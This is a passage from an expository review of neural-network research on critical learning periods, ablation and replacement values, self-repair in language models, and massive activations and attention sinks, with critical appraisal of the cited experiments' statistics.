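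Blur also shifted where most of the information was, from the middle layers to the last layer. If the clean images came early enough, the middle layers regained their importance, but if they came late, the distribution hardly changed. The researchers took this to mean that the network had lost the ability to reorganise. Their measurements show only that it did not reorganise under the training it received, and different training might have made it do so.

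### Why the first path to learn takes the task

The multilayer two-path network of Kleinman and colleagues makes the cause of critical periods easier to see. As in the one-layer example, the strengths *a* and *b* have to add up to 1. Suppose that each path has *D* layers with one weight apiece, and that all the weights in path *a* start at the same value, *w*. The strength of the path is the product of its weights, so *a* = *w*ᴰ. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes each weight at this rate:

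rate of change of *w* = *w*ᴰ⁻¹ × (1 − *a* − *b*)

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for both paths. The factor in front of it depends on the path's own weights, because changing one weight has little effect on the output when the other weights in its path are small.

With one layer, the factor is 1, and a small difference at the start stays small. With two layers, the factor is *w*, so both paths grow by the same percentage and keep their original ratio. With more than two layers, the stronger path grows by a larger percentage than the weaker one, so the ratio between them increases until no error remains.

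If *a* starts at 0.02 and *b* at 0.01, the equation gives these final strengths:

| Layers in each path | Final strength of *a* | Final strength of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.027 |

Blocking path *b* for a while gives *a* a lead in the same way. If *a* has learned the whole task by the time the block ends, almost no error is left for *b* to learn from. This can happen even with one layer if the block lasts long enough. Depth makes a short block more damaging because it magnifies the lead. A late block does little because both paths have already learned their share, leaving no error for the open path to remove.

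Real tasks have many features, and a deep linear network first learns those that account for most of the data. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one path midway through training, the features that both paths had already learned stayed divided between them, and the open path alone learned the remaining features. A critical period can therefore end at different times for different features of the same task.

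Another experiment shows that the blocked path could still learn. The researchers blocked path *b* for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed path *a*'s ability to learn one feature. When the block ended, path *b* learned only that feature. It had been idle because path *a* had already learned everything else. A 1972 experiment with kittens gave a similar result. When part of the open eye's retina was damaged, the eye that had been covered still learned to use the corresponding part of the scene.

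In this network, the block changes which path the network relies on but doesn't reduce accuracy, since the strengths add up to 1 in every case. To explain a loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues trained a second kind of linear network to fill in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. Training it on a different table first could make its predictions worse. This happened when features left over from the first table fitted the known entries of the second well enough but predicted the missing ones badly. Something similar may have happened to the image networks. If coarse features and memorised examples already gave the right answers on the training images, little error remained to make them learn fine detail.

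### Whether the harm is permanent

If the network fails to recover because training no longer changes its weights enough, a higher learning rate should help. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The blur experiment gave much the same result as before. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its original value at the switch to clean images, the gap in final accuracy almost closed. The higher the new learning rate, the better the network recovered.

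The original learning-rate schedule had put the disturbed networks at a disadvantage. The rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, including those with blurred images. It was down to about 0.016 after 60 epochs of blur and about 0.0014 after 140. A network that first saw clean images late therefore had to learn from them in much smaller steps than one that saw them from the beginning.

The shrinking learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate. But Pawlak suggests that a constant rate can be too low to move a network away from what it learned first. This fits the finding that large steps push the parallel paths of a linear network back towards equal contributions. The early experiments showed that the harm outlasted 160 epochs of one kind of training, which does not establish that it was irreversible.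 A claim that a network cannot learn something needs a test with a well-chosen learning rate.

The kind of disturbance mattered too. At moderate severity, changing the brightness or colour saturation of the images did no measurable harm, while coarse pixels or distortion of the local structure lowered final accuracy by more than two percentage points. Training first on too few undistorted images could also cause a critical period. When Pawlak started with only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the full set, final accuracy fell further than after blurring. In this case, resetting the learning rate removed the loss completely.

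Disturbances limited to some classes were harder to detect, and raising the learning rate helped less. After Pawlak corrupted the images of only certain classes early in training, the network later tended to mistake other images for members of those classes. Overall accuracy could still remain high, so an average score can miss lasting harm to a small part of what a network has learned.

### Removing a part at different times

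Blurring the images and blocking a path can both produce a critical period, but only blocking a path tests what a component contributes. With blurred images, the whole network keeps learning, and what it learns may interfere with later learning. If a path is blocked instead, the rest of the network learns the correct task without it, and the path may no longer be needed. In both cases, restoring what was changed does not bring the network to the state it would have reached without the disturbance.

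Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, removed a component of a network at several points in training. Von Economo neurons are large cells found in a few areas of the human brain, and people with one form of dementia lose them early. Keskin's network had 2,000 interconnected ordinary units and 40 units modelled on these cells. The 40 units formed a direct path from the input to the output. All the units communicated in brief pulses, or spikes. The network had to tell rapid, bursty trains of spikes from slow ones, which is not a social task despite the paper's title.

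Keskin trained networks from 50 sets of starting weights, each with and without the direct path. Of the 50 networks with the path, 49 learned the task, compared with only 35 of the 50 without it, although those 35 ended up about as accurate as the networks that had it. In a separate test, Keskin switched off the direct path in 20 trained networks. Sixteen were unaffected, three lost a little accuracy, and one fell from 98.9% to 62.0%, where guessing would give about 50%.

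Overall, the direct path's training effect was therefore larger than its ablation effect, the reverse of what Tian found with the genome networks. The result also limits how far the "winner-takes-all" account applies, because in most networks the direct path did not end up doing the task alone, even though it was there from the start.

It is less clear why the path helped. Keskin proposed that it gives the learning signal a route around the connections among the ordinary units, where the signal can fade or become unstable. If so, the slopes in those connections should have been smaller without the path, but they were on average 1.5 times as large. Keskin also did not test a plain connection from input to output, so the benefit may come from having any shortcut rather than from the special properties of the 40 units.

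To find out when the path matters, Keskin removed it permanently at different epochs of a 50-epoch training run:

| Epoch of removal | Networks | Failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (path never present) | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 |
| 50 (path kept throughout) | 12 | 0 |

Keskin calls the apparent danger in the middle of training a "dependency trap". On this account, a network that never has the path learns without it, but one that has it for a few epochs comes to depend on it and fails when it disappears. The results from one set of starting weights fit this idea well, since the network learned when the path was absent from the start, failed when it disappeared at epoch 5, and learned when it disappeared at epoch 10 or later.

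The evidence for a trap is weak, though. Only four runs failed, and they came from three sets of starting weights. If the four failures had fallen at random among the 62 runs, all of them would have landed in the three middle rows about 12% of the time. Comparing only removal at epoch 0 with removal at epoch 5 is even less informative, since a difference of two failures in 13 could easily be chance.

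The zero in the first row is also suspicious. In the first experiment, 30% of networks without the path failed. At that rate, the chance of no failures among 13 networks is 0.7¹³, or about 1%, so the result is evidence against the 30% rate, although Keskin describes it as consistent with that rate. The failure rate also varied within the first experiment: two of the first 25 networks without the path failed, compared with 13 of the remaining 25. Such an uneven split would have been very unlikely if the true rate had been the same throughout. At the 8% rate of the first 25 networks, 13 networks in a row would succeed about a third of the time. The timing experiment may have used conditions in which few networks fail.

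The scoring is also a problem. A network counted as successful if its accuracy reached 80% at any point in training, so one that learned the task by epoch 20 and collapsed when the path was removed at epoch 25 would have counted as a success. The table may therefore miss some cases of dependence. The network that failed after removal at epoch 25 had not learned the task by then, so its failure cannot have been the loss of a skill it already had. A convincing test would need many more networks, with accuracy recorded just before the removal and again at the end of training.

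### Early exposure and later forgetting

How firmly a network retains something may also depend on when it learned it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models in three stages. They pretrained each model on general web text, trained it on a target subject such as music, and then fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part of the target text into pretraining. Most of the models had 135 million weights, and a larger version had a billion.

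In the second stage, the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving, so the models with and without early exposure finished with almost the same loss on music. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more of the music text during pretraining had forgotten less. The researchers could not have predicted this difference by testing the skill straight after the second stage.

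The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which could have explained the result. So Feng and colleagues ran another comparison where every model saw the music text exactly once, split in different proportions between pretraining and the second stage. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest initial loss on music. Moving some into pretraining raised that loss but improved retention after the chemistry training. The timing of the exposure therefore had an effect separate from its amount.

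Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is a product of weights, as in the two-path network. A feature whose weights are all zero cannot start to grow, because each weight's slope is multiplied by the other weight. In the model, pretraining on general text alone never develops the features that only music uses. Later training on music therefore alters features that music shares with other subjects, and fine-tuning on chemistry overwrites those changes. Including a little music in pretraining is enough to develop separate features for it, which fine-tuning on chemistry does not change because chemistry text does not activate them.

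A real network starts with small random weights rather than zeros, so late training on music could probably also develop some separate features, but more slowly. Feng and colleagues measured the models' losses and did not look inside them for such features. But the prediction fits their results, and they found the same pattern when they replaced music or chemistry with instruction-following.

If a model acquires a dangerous capability from text scattered through pretraining, the same durability may keep much of it in place through ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects. However, Feng and colleagues studied accidental forgetting, while a developer trying to remove a capability can train against it directly. The study gives a reason to expect that early learning will be harder to undo, but it does not measure how well deliberate removal works.

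## Switching off parts of finished models

Retraining a large language model without one of its parts is expensive, so most of the evidence about what those parts do comes from ablating finished models. The results are hard to interpret because the experimenter has to put something in place of the missing output, and because self-repair may hide some of the loss.

### What to put in the component's place

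To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the network on an ordinary input and replaces the component's output before the later layers use it. The replacement is usually zero, the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on another input picked at random (resample ablation).

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, even though it looks like the natural choice. Suppose a component outputs 9 when the right answer is A and 11 when it is B, and a later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result as evidence. Setting the component to zero would give that layer a result of −10, instead of the usual −1 or 1, which it would treat as strong evidence for A.

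| Replacement | Value | What is left after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10, ten times the normal evidence for A |
| Mean | 10 | 0, no evidence either way |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1, correct half the time by luck |

All three replacements remove the same information, because none depends on the current input, but they do different amounts of harm. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading replacement values "spoofing". A misleading value can make the network treat one input as another, or create a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

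To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage, keeping the weights fixed. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from its possible values, and none of those is lower than the loss from the best constant.

Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Their test sentences mention two people and then repeat one name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should finish this with "Mary", the name that appears only once. For the median attention head or MLP layer, substituting the best constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as substituting the mean. So on this task, most of the damage measured by the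 usual methods comes from the replacement value.

The choice of replacement value also matters when researchers instead keep only the components they think perform a task and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the same set of components preserved 33% of a model's predictions when the rest were replaced with zeros, but only 3% when they were replaced with resampled values. Zeros inflated the result because they also removed the components that push against the model's answer.

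### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a language model while working out how GPT-2 Small solves the task with the two names. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured performance as the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

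The researchers traced most of the computation to 26 heads. At the end of the chain, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but gave no clue to the answer.

When the researchers ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. They picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but the other four behaved differently, and one of those appeared to copy the repeated name.

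The MLP layers showed redundancy too. In early tests, the model still did well when the researchers ablated any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated all of those layers together. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads, since removing random units throughout training favors networks that are robust to missing parts.

### The Hydra effect

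A year later, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reported self-repair in a larger model trained without dropout. The model had 7 billion weights and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

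The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

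Later attention layers partly compensated for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped promoting that answer. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

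Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2 Small. It remained unclear why a network would compensate for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor networks that can work without them.

### Copy suppression

Some self-repair comes from a head that normally suppresses other heads' predictions. Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict "love" again. Head 7 in layer 10 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this mechanism accounted for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

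In the two-name task, the head lowers the logit of the correct name because the name movers are copying a name that has already appeared. When an experimenter ablates the name movers, there is less copying to suppress, so the head stops lowering that logit. The logit difference therefore falls by less than the name movers had contributed. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the task, although neither took over the copying.

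The backup heads did copy the name, but they too responded to the name movers, attending less to a name while the name movers were copying it and more once the copying stopped.

### Common, partial and noisy

These experiments used narrow tasks, so it was possible that self-repair was rare elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text from the pretraining data. They ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using up to a million tokens per model, and defined:

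self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. For each head, the researchers averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. On average, it made up for only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

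Part of the repair came from a step that involves no other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, *S*. A useful head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by the new, smaller size *S*′ then enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

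Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The replacement value again affected the result. For one head they examined closely, the stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

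Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons could account for much of this effect. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In a smaller model, no single neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

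Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They speculated that several layers can do the same job, with a later layer doing it only if earlier ones have not. The backup heads fit this idea, since they sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no part of the model has been switched off. Self-repair did not seem to occur for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

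A model can keep such an ability without any repair if other heads were already doing part of the work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five leading induction heads never abolished a model's ability to exploit repetition, though models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of it. In four models, the damage from ablating these five heads and the damage from ablating the rest of their group added up to well over the damage from ablating the whole group at once. The two sets of heads therefore look more like successive steps in one process than spare copies, since removing one spare copy would do little damage and removing both would do a lot.

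### A response that was there all along

The earlier experiments compared an intact network with one in which a component had lost its normal output. That comparison cannot show whether a later part switches on after the loss or always responds in proportion to the signal it receives. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguished the two possibilities by varying the strength of the signal.

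Researchers asked four language models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the model's margin in favour of the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values on a scale called λ (lambda). At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal value for the statement, and at λ = −1, it has its value for the partner. At λ = 0, it is halfway between the two, so its value doesn't indicate either verdict.

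At each setting, they measured how much later directions in the network contributed to the right verdict. Most of these directions were single neurons. The contribution approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later part contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and the slope γ (gamma) is how strongly it responds to that signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights because their slopes were negative, meaning they opposed the core signal. The other 16 reinforced it. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of a direction's range of response.

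To see how a counterweight can look like repair, suppose the core part contributes 5 units to the output and a later part has own = 0.8 and γ = −2.

| | Signal present (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Core part | 5 | 0 |
| Later part | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Output | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Removing 5 units lowers the output by only 3 because the later part offsets 40% of the loss. The later part follows the same rule before and after the removal, so this apparent repair doesn't involve any new part switching on. A test at λ = ½ could confirm this. A part that follows the rule would contribute −0.2 there, while one that switched on only after the signal had gone would still contribute −1.2.

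The rule could also explain why backup heads seem to do nothing in an intact network. With own = 2 and γ = −2, a head contributes nothing while the signal is present and 2 units once it is gone. Ahmad and colleagues checked this by returning to GPT-2 Small and the two names. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it.

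The λ scale also helps explain why different ablations disagree. In the earlier example with outputs of 9 and 11, mean ablation corresponds to λ = 0 and resampling to 1 or −1. Zero ablation corresponds to −10 when the answer is B and +10 when it is A, so it reverses the signal in one case and exaggerates it in the other. Even mean ablation can miss the neutral point for a particular pair of statements, and in the experiments it was sometimes as far from zero as 5.1. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw may come from ablation changing the signal by uneven amounts, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

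Their evidence comes mostly from one kind of task, giving a true-or-false verdict in a single token. They also chose directions whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the split of 52 to 16 may not hold for the whole network. Most responses level off once λ goes beyond −1. Where the rule does hold, the test points lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit just as well as a straight line.

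The rule may not cover all self-repair either. Ahmad and colleagues say they have not ruled out parts that become active only after an ablation. They excluded rescaling by the normalisation layer as the main cause in their experiments, partly because many contributions changed sign, which rescaling cannot do. But they mostly swapped signals rather than deleting them, and they accept that rescaling matters more with deletion. They also leave open why training produces counterweights, and whether the same rule explains the partial return of abilities after unlearning.

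For someone trying to remove a capability, it makes little difference whether the later part was recruited or had been responding all along. In the invented case, the later part's 0.8 units remain after the removal, and further training could build on them.

### The same heads at different stages of training

What a network relies on can change during training. Researchers can study such changes in the Pythia language models because the developers released copies saved throughout training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested these copies on the task with the two names. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the Pythia model with 160 million weights preferred the correct name in only 32% of sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Its loss on ordinary text was still falling steadily. Nine other training runs of models this size went through a similar dip.

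To find the cause, the researchers selected 21 heads, out of the model's 144, that seemed to be doing harm at that stage. They then replaced these heads' outputs on new sentences with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated, which improved the logit difference by 0.80. The same procedure improved it by 0.29 in a model with 410 million weights and by 0.38 in one with a billion. The heads were copying the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

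Dahiya and Blondin tested the same sets of heads again later in training. In the released 160-million-weight model, the heads that had been harmful eventually became useful, so replacing their outputs made the answers worse. In a second, separately trained model of that size, the heads became less harmful but did not become useful.

Another head in the released model developed differently. By the end of training it lowered the logit of the repeated name, and ablating it cut the average logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. It directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000. In two GPT-2 models, ablating the heads that would later lower the repeated name's logit changed almost nothing at step 1,500. At the end of training, ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. An early test would have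 suggested that these heads did not matter, much as tests of young monkeys missed deficits that appeared as they grew up.

The early network could already use this kind of suppression. When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's weights into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. But they did not intervene while the models were learning, so they could not tell whether suppression develops only because copying comes first. Testing this would require blocking copying during training and seeing whether suppression still appears.

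Observing what an attention head attends to is no substitute for removing it to test its importance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a fixed set of heads through 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. Their characteristic attention pattern grew steadily stronger, but they did not become more important for any of the tasks tested.

### What an ablation can establish

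If ablating a component harms performance, and the harm persists with different replacement values, the network currently relies on that component for those inputs, but this does not show what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, and compares self-repair in language models with the finches whose songs deteriorated under sudden silencing but recovered after a permanent lesion. If ablation does no harm, ablating suspected backups at the same time, or varying the strength of the signal, can help show whether other parts compensated.

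Even a perfect ablation could not show whether the network needed the component to learn. Tian's genome networks relied heavily on blocks they could have learned to do almost entirely without. Most of Keskin's networks did not need their direct path once trained, even though having it had made learning more reliable.

An ablation also can't show whether a capability would return with further training. Suppose a language model stops answering questions about dangerous pathogens when a developer switches off a few of its attention heads. The model normally relies on these heads to answer, but much of the knowledge may be stored elsewhere, and a little fine-tuning might be enough for the model to use it without them. Because an ablation test involves no training, two models could do equally badly on it and still differ greatly in how quickly they would relearn the answers.

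## Training without a part or a mechanism

To find out whether a network needs a part in order to learn, researchers have to train another network without it. In some experiments they leave the part out, and in others they change the design or the loss so that a particular mechanism does not develop.

### Why Tian's two tests disagreed

On simulated genomes, ablating the long-range blocks in Tian's genome networks after training lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much as training without them. On real genomes the ratio was 16.1, but that figure is rough because the accuracy loss from training without the blocks was small and varied a good deal across the three training runs.

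The normalisation layers behind this gap add information about the whole sequence to the value at each position. For example, if such a layer subtracts the sequence's average from every value, a value of 2 becomes 1 when the average is 1, and −1 when the average is 3. Later layers can use this information even if their own filters cover only a few neighbouring positions.

An experimenter who changed one position at a time would probably miss this. Each average in Tian's networks covers 4,096 positions in eight channels, so changing one distant value has only about 0.003% of the effect of changing a position's own value. Together, though, the other values influence the output as strongly as the position's own value does. If every value rises by the same amount, so does the average, and the output stays the same, so the other values must exactly cancel the position's own influence.

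How useful the average is depends on the task. The networks had to identify which of two populations each stretch of a genome came from, and these labels come in long runs. When nearly the whole sequence has one label, knowing the more common label is almost enough to label every position. In a simpler artificial task where labels rarely changed, Tian calculated that the best possible method would reach 97.6% accuracy using the whole sequence and about 55% using nine positions. A network whose filters covered only nine positions scored 96.7%, because its normalisation layers supplied most of the information the filters missed. When labels changed about ten times per sequence, the average was much less informative about any one position, and the long-range blocks became almost as useful as they were to networks without this hidden path.

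Tian also trained the same design with five normalisation schemes and removed the long-range blocks from each in both ways. The drops in accuracy below are in percentage points, measured on simulated genomes of one difficulty.

| What the averages cover | Lost by ablation | Lost by training without the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| Channels, separately at each position | 43.7 | 37.4 |
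| Positions during training, replaced by fixed values afterwards | 46.6 | 36.9 |
| Positions | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| Positions and channels | 41.0 | 4.5 |

Ablation caused a drop of 41 to 47 points in all five networks, so ablation alone would suggest that the blocks were about equally important in each. Training without the blocks showed that three of the designs needed them, while the other two could get nearly all of the same information from the averages. The third row is a useful control because its layers averaged over positions during training but not during testing, and the networks behaved as though the path did not exist.

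Ablation also misleadingly suggested that hard tasks depend much more than easy ones on long-range blocks. In a version of the experiment that removed fewer blocks, Tian made the two populations harder to tell apart and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy survived. After ablation, this share fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. For networks trained without those blocks, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

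Retraining after a removal predates this work. Attribution methods rank the features of an input by how much they contributed to a network's answer. A simple way to check a ranking is to delete the top features and see how far accuracy falls, but accuracy may fall just because the network was never trained on such damaged inputs. Tian cites a 2019 study in which Hooker and colleagues removed the features and then retrained, which overturned the ranking of the attribution methods. But a retrained network may learn to use other features that carry the same information, so a small drop in accuracy does not show that the original network ignored the deleted ones.

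### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many large language models, a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, a short sentence produced about 40,000 numbers at each layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was above 2,000, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in the same two channels whatever the text was about, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

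Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention without being relevant. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. Even when none of them is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how massive activations help produce these sinks. Normalisation divides a token's values by their overall size, so a few huge values leave the others close to zero, and the normalised values are almost the same in every text. Heads can then learn to recognise this constant pattern.

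When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero at the layer where they first appeared, the model's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, and neither did replacing the massive activations with their average values.

Massive activations are an extreme case of the problem with replacement values in ablation. They carry almost no information about the text, but later layers rely on their presence, so they look indispensable under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation.

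Not every model collapses. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are some of their results on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
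|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon 2, 11 billion | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues could not find a clear predictor of which models would collapse. Evidently, models that look alike from outside can depend on the same feature to very different degrees.

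### Models that never form them

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to test whether a model needs massive activations. They gave each head an extra learned target for attention, separate from the text, which a head with nothing to attend to could use instead of the first token. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and never developed massive activations. Owen and colleagues later found that this change does not prevent massive activations in every model.

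Other researchers gave the heads a more direct way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate that the network computes from the current token:

gated output = head's output × σ(*W* × current token's numbers)

Here *W* is a set of learned weights, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 removes nearly all of the head's output for that token. In models with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens, gating reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation in a layer fell from 1,053 to 94 on average, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

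Since the gates add weights, some of the improvement could have come from the model being larger. To check this, Qiu and colleagues trained models with additional heads or other extra parts, and the best of these reached only 5.95. A version with a single gate per head reached 5.79 and added just 1.6 million weights. When they tried gates that didn't vary with the text, the first token still received 36.4% of attention, so most of the effect depends on opening and closing heads according to the text.

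One variant placed the gate earlier in the attention calculation. It lowered the average peak activation to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. Attention sinks can therefore exist without massive activations of the usual size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated the two more thoroughly by training Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time.

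| Change | Perplexity | Measure of attention sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Different placement of normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss counted only from the 1,024th token onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The new normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. Ignoring the loss on early tokens made sinks much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity barely changed in any of these models. A standard model's dependence on massive activations is therefore avoidable, even though zeroing them after training may wreck the model.

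The gating experiments, however, keep the function that attention sinks perform. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that an attention sink turns a head off when the head has nothing to contribute. The gate also does this. These models therefore show that a transformer can learn without sinks when it has a substitute, not that it can learn without any way to turn heads off. The change in normalisation is better evidence that massive activations are unnecessary, since it limits their size without adding a gate.

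Gating helped a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on, an effect that ordinary perplexity would not reveal. Qiu and colleagues extended models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens to handle 128,000, without training them on texts of that length. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7, although they had been nearly equal at 32,000 tokens before the extension. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relied on its sinks, which adapted poorly to the change. The gates may also have helped for some other reason.

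### Parts that training rebuilds

A part removed from a model may come back if training still favours what the part did. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the idea that massive activations arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working space and the source of the final answer. Vemula split the stream in two, so that intermediate calculations could overwrite the first stream while the second held the representation the model reads out. Models with 160 million and 290 million weights still formed massive activations in the second stream, again on the first token.

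Vemula takes this to mean that massive activations probably have a function. That fits the other results if the function depends on the network's design. Splitting the stream gave the heads no new way to turn off and didn't change whatever else favours large activations, whereas the gates and the altered normalisation changed those conditions.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) removed a massive activation from a model with 51 million weights partway through training. They set the weights that write to the activation's channel to zero at every layer, then resumed training for a few hundred steps. As a control, they trained an undisturbed copy on the same data in the same order. Training rebuilt the missing activation and, in a later phase, also shrank one that the researchers had doubled.

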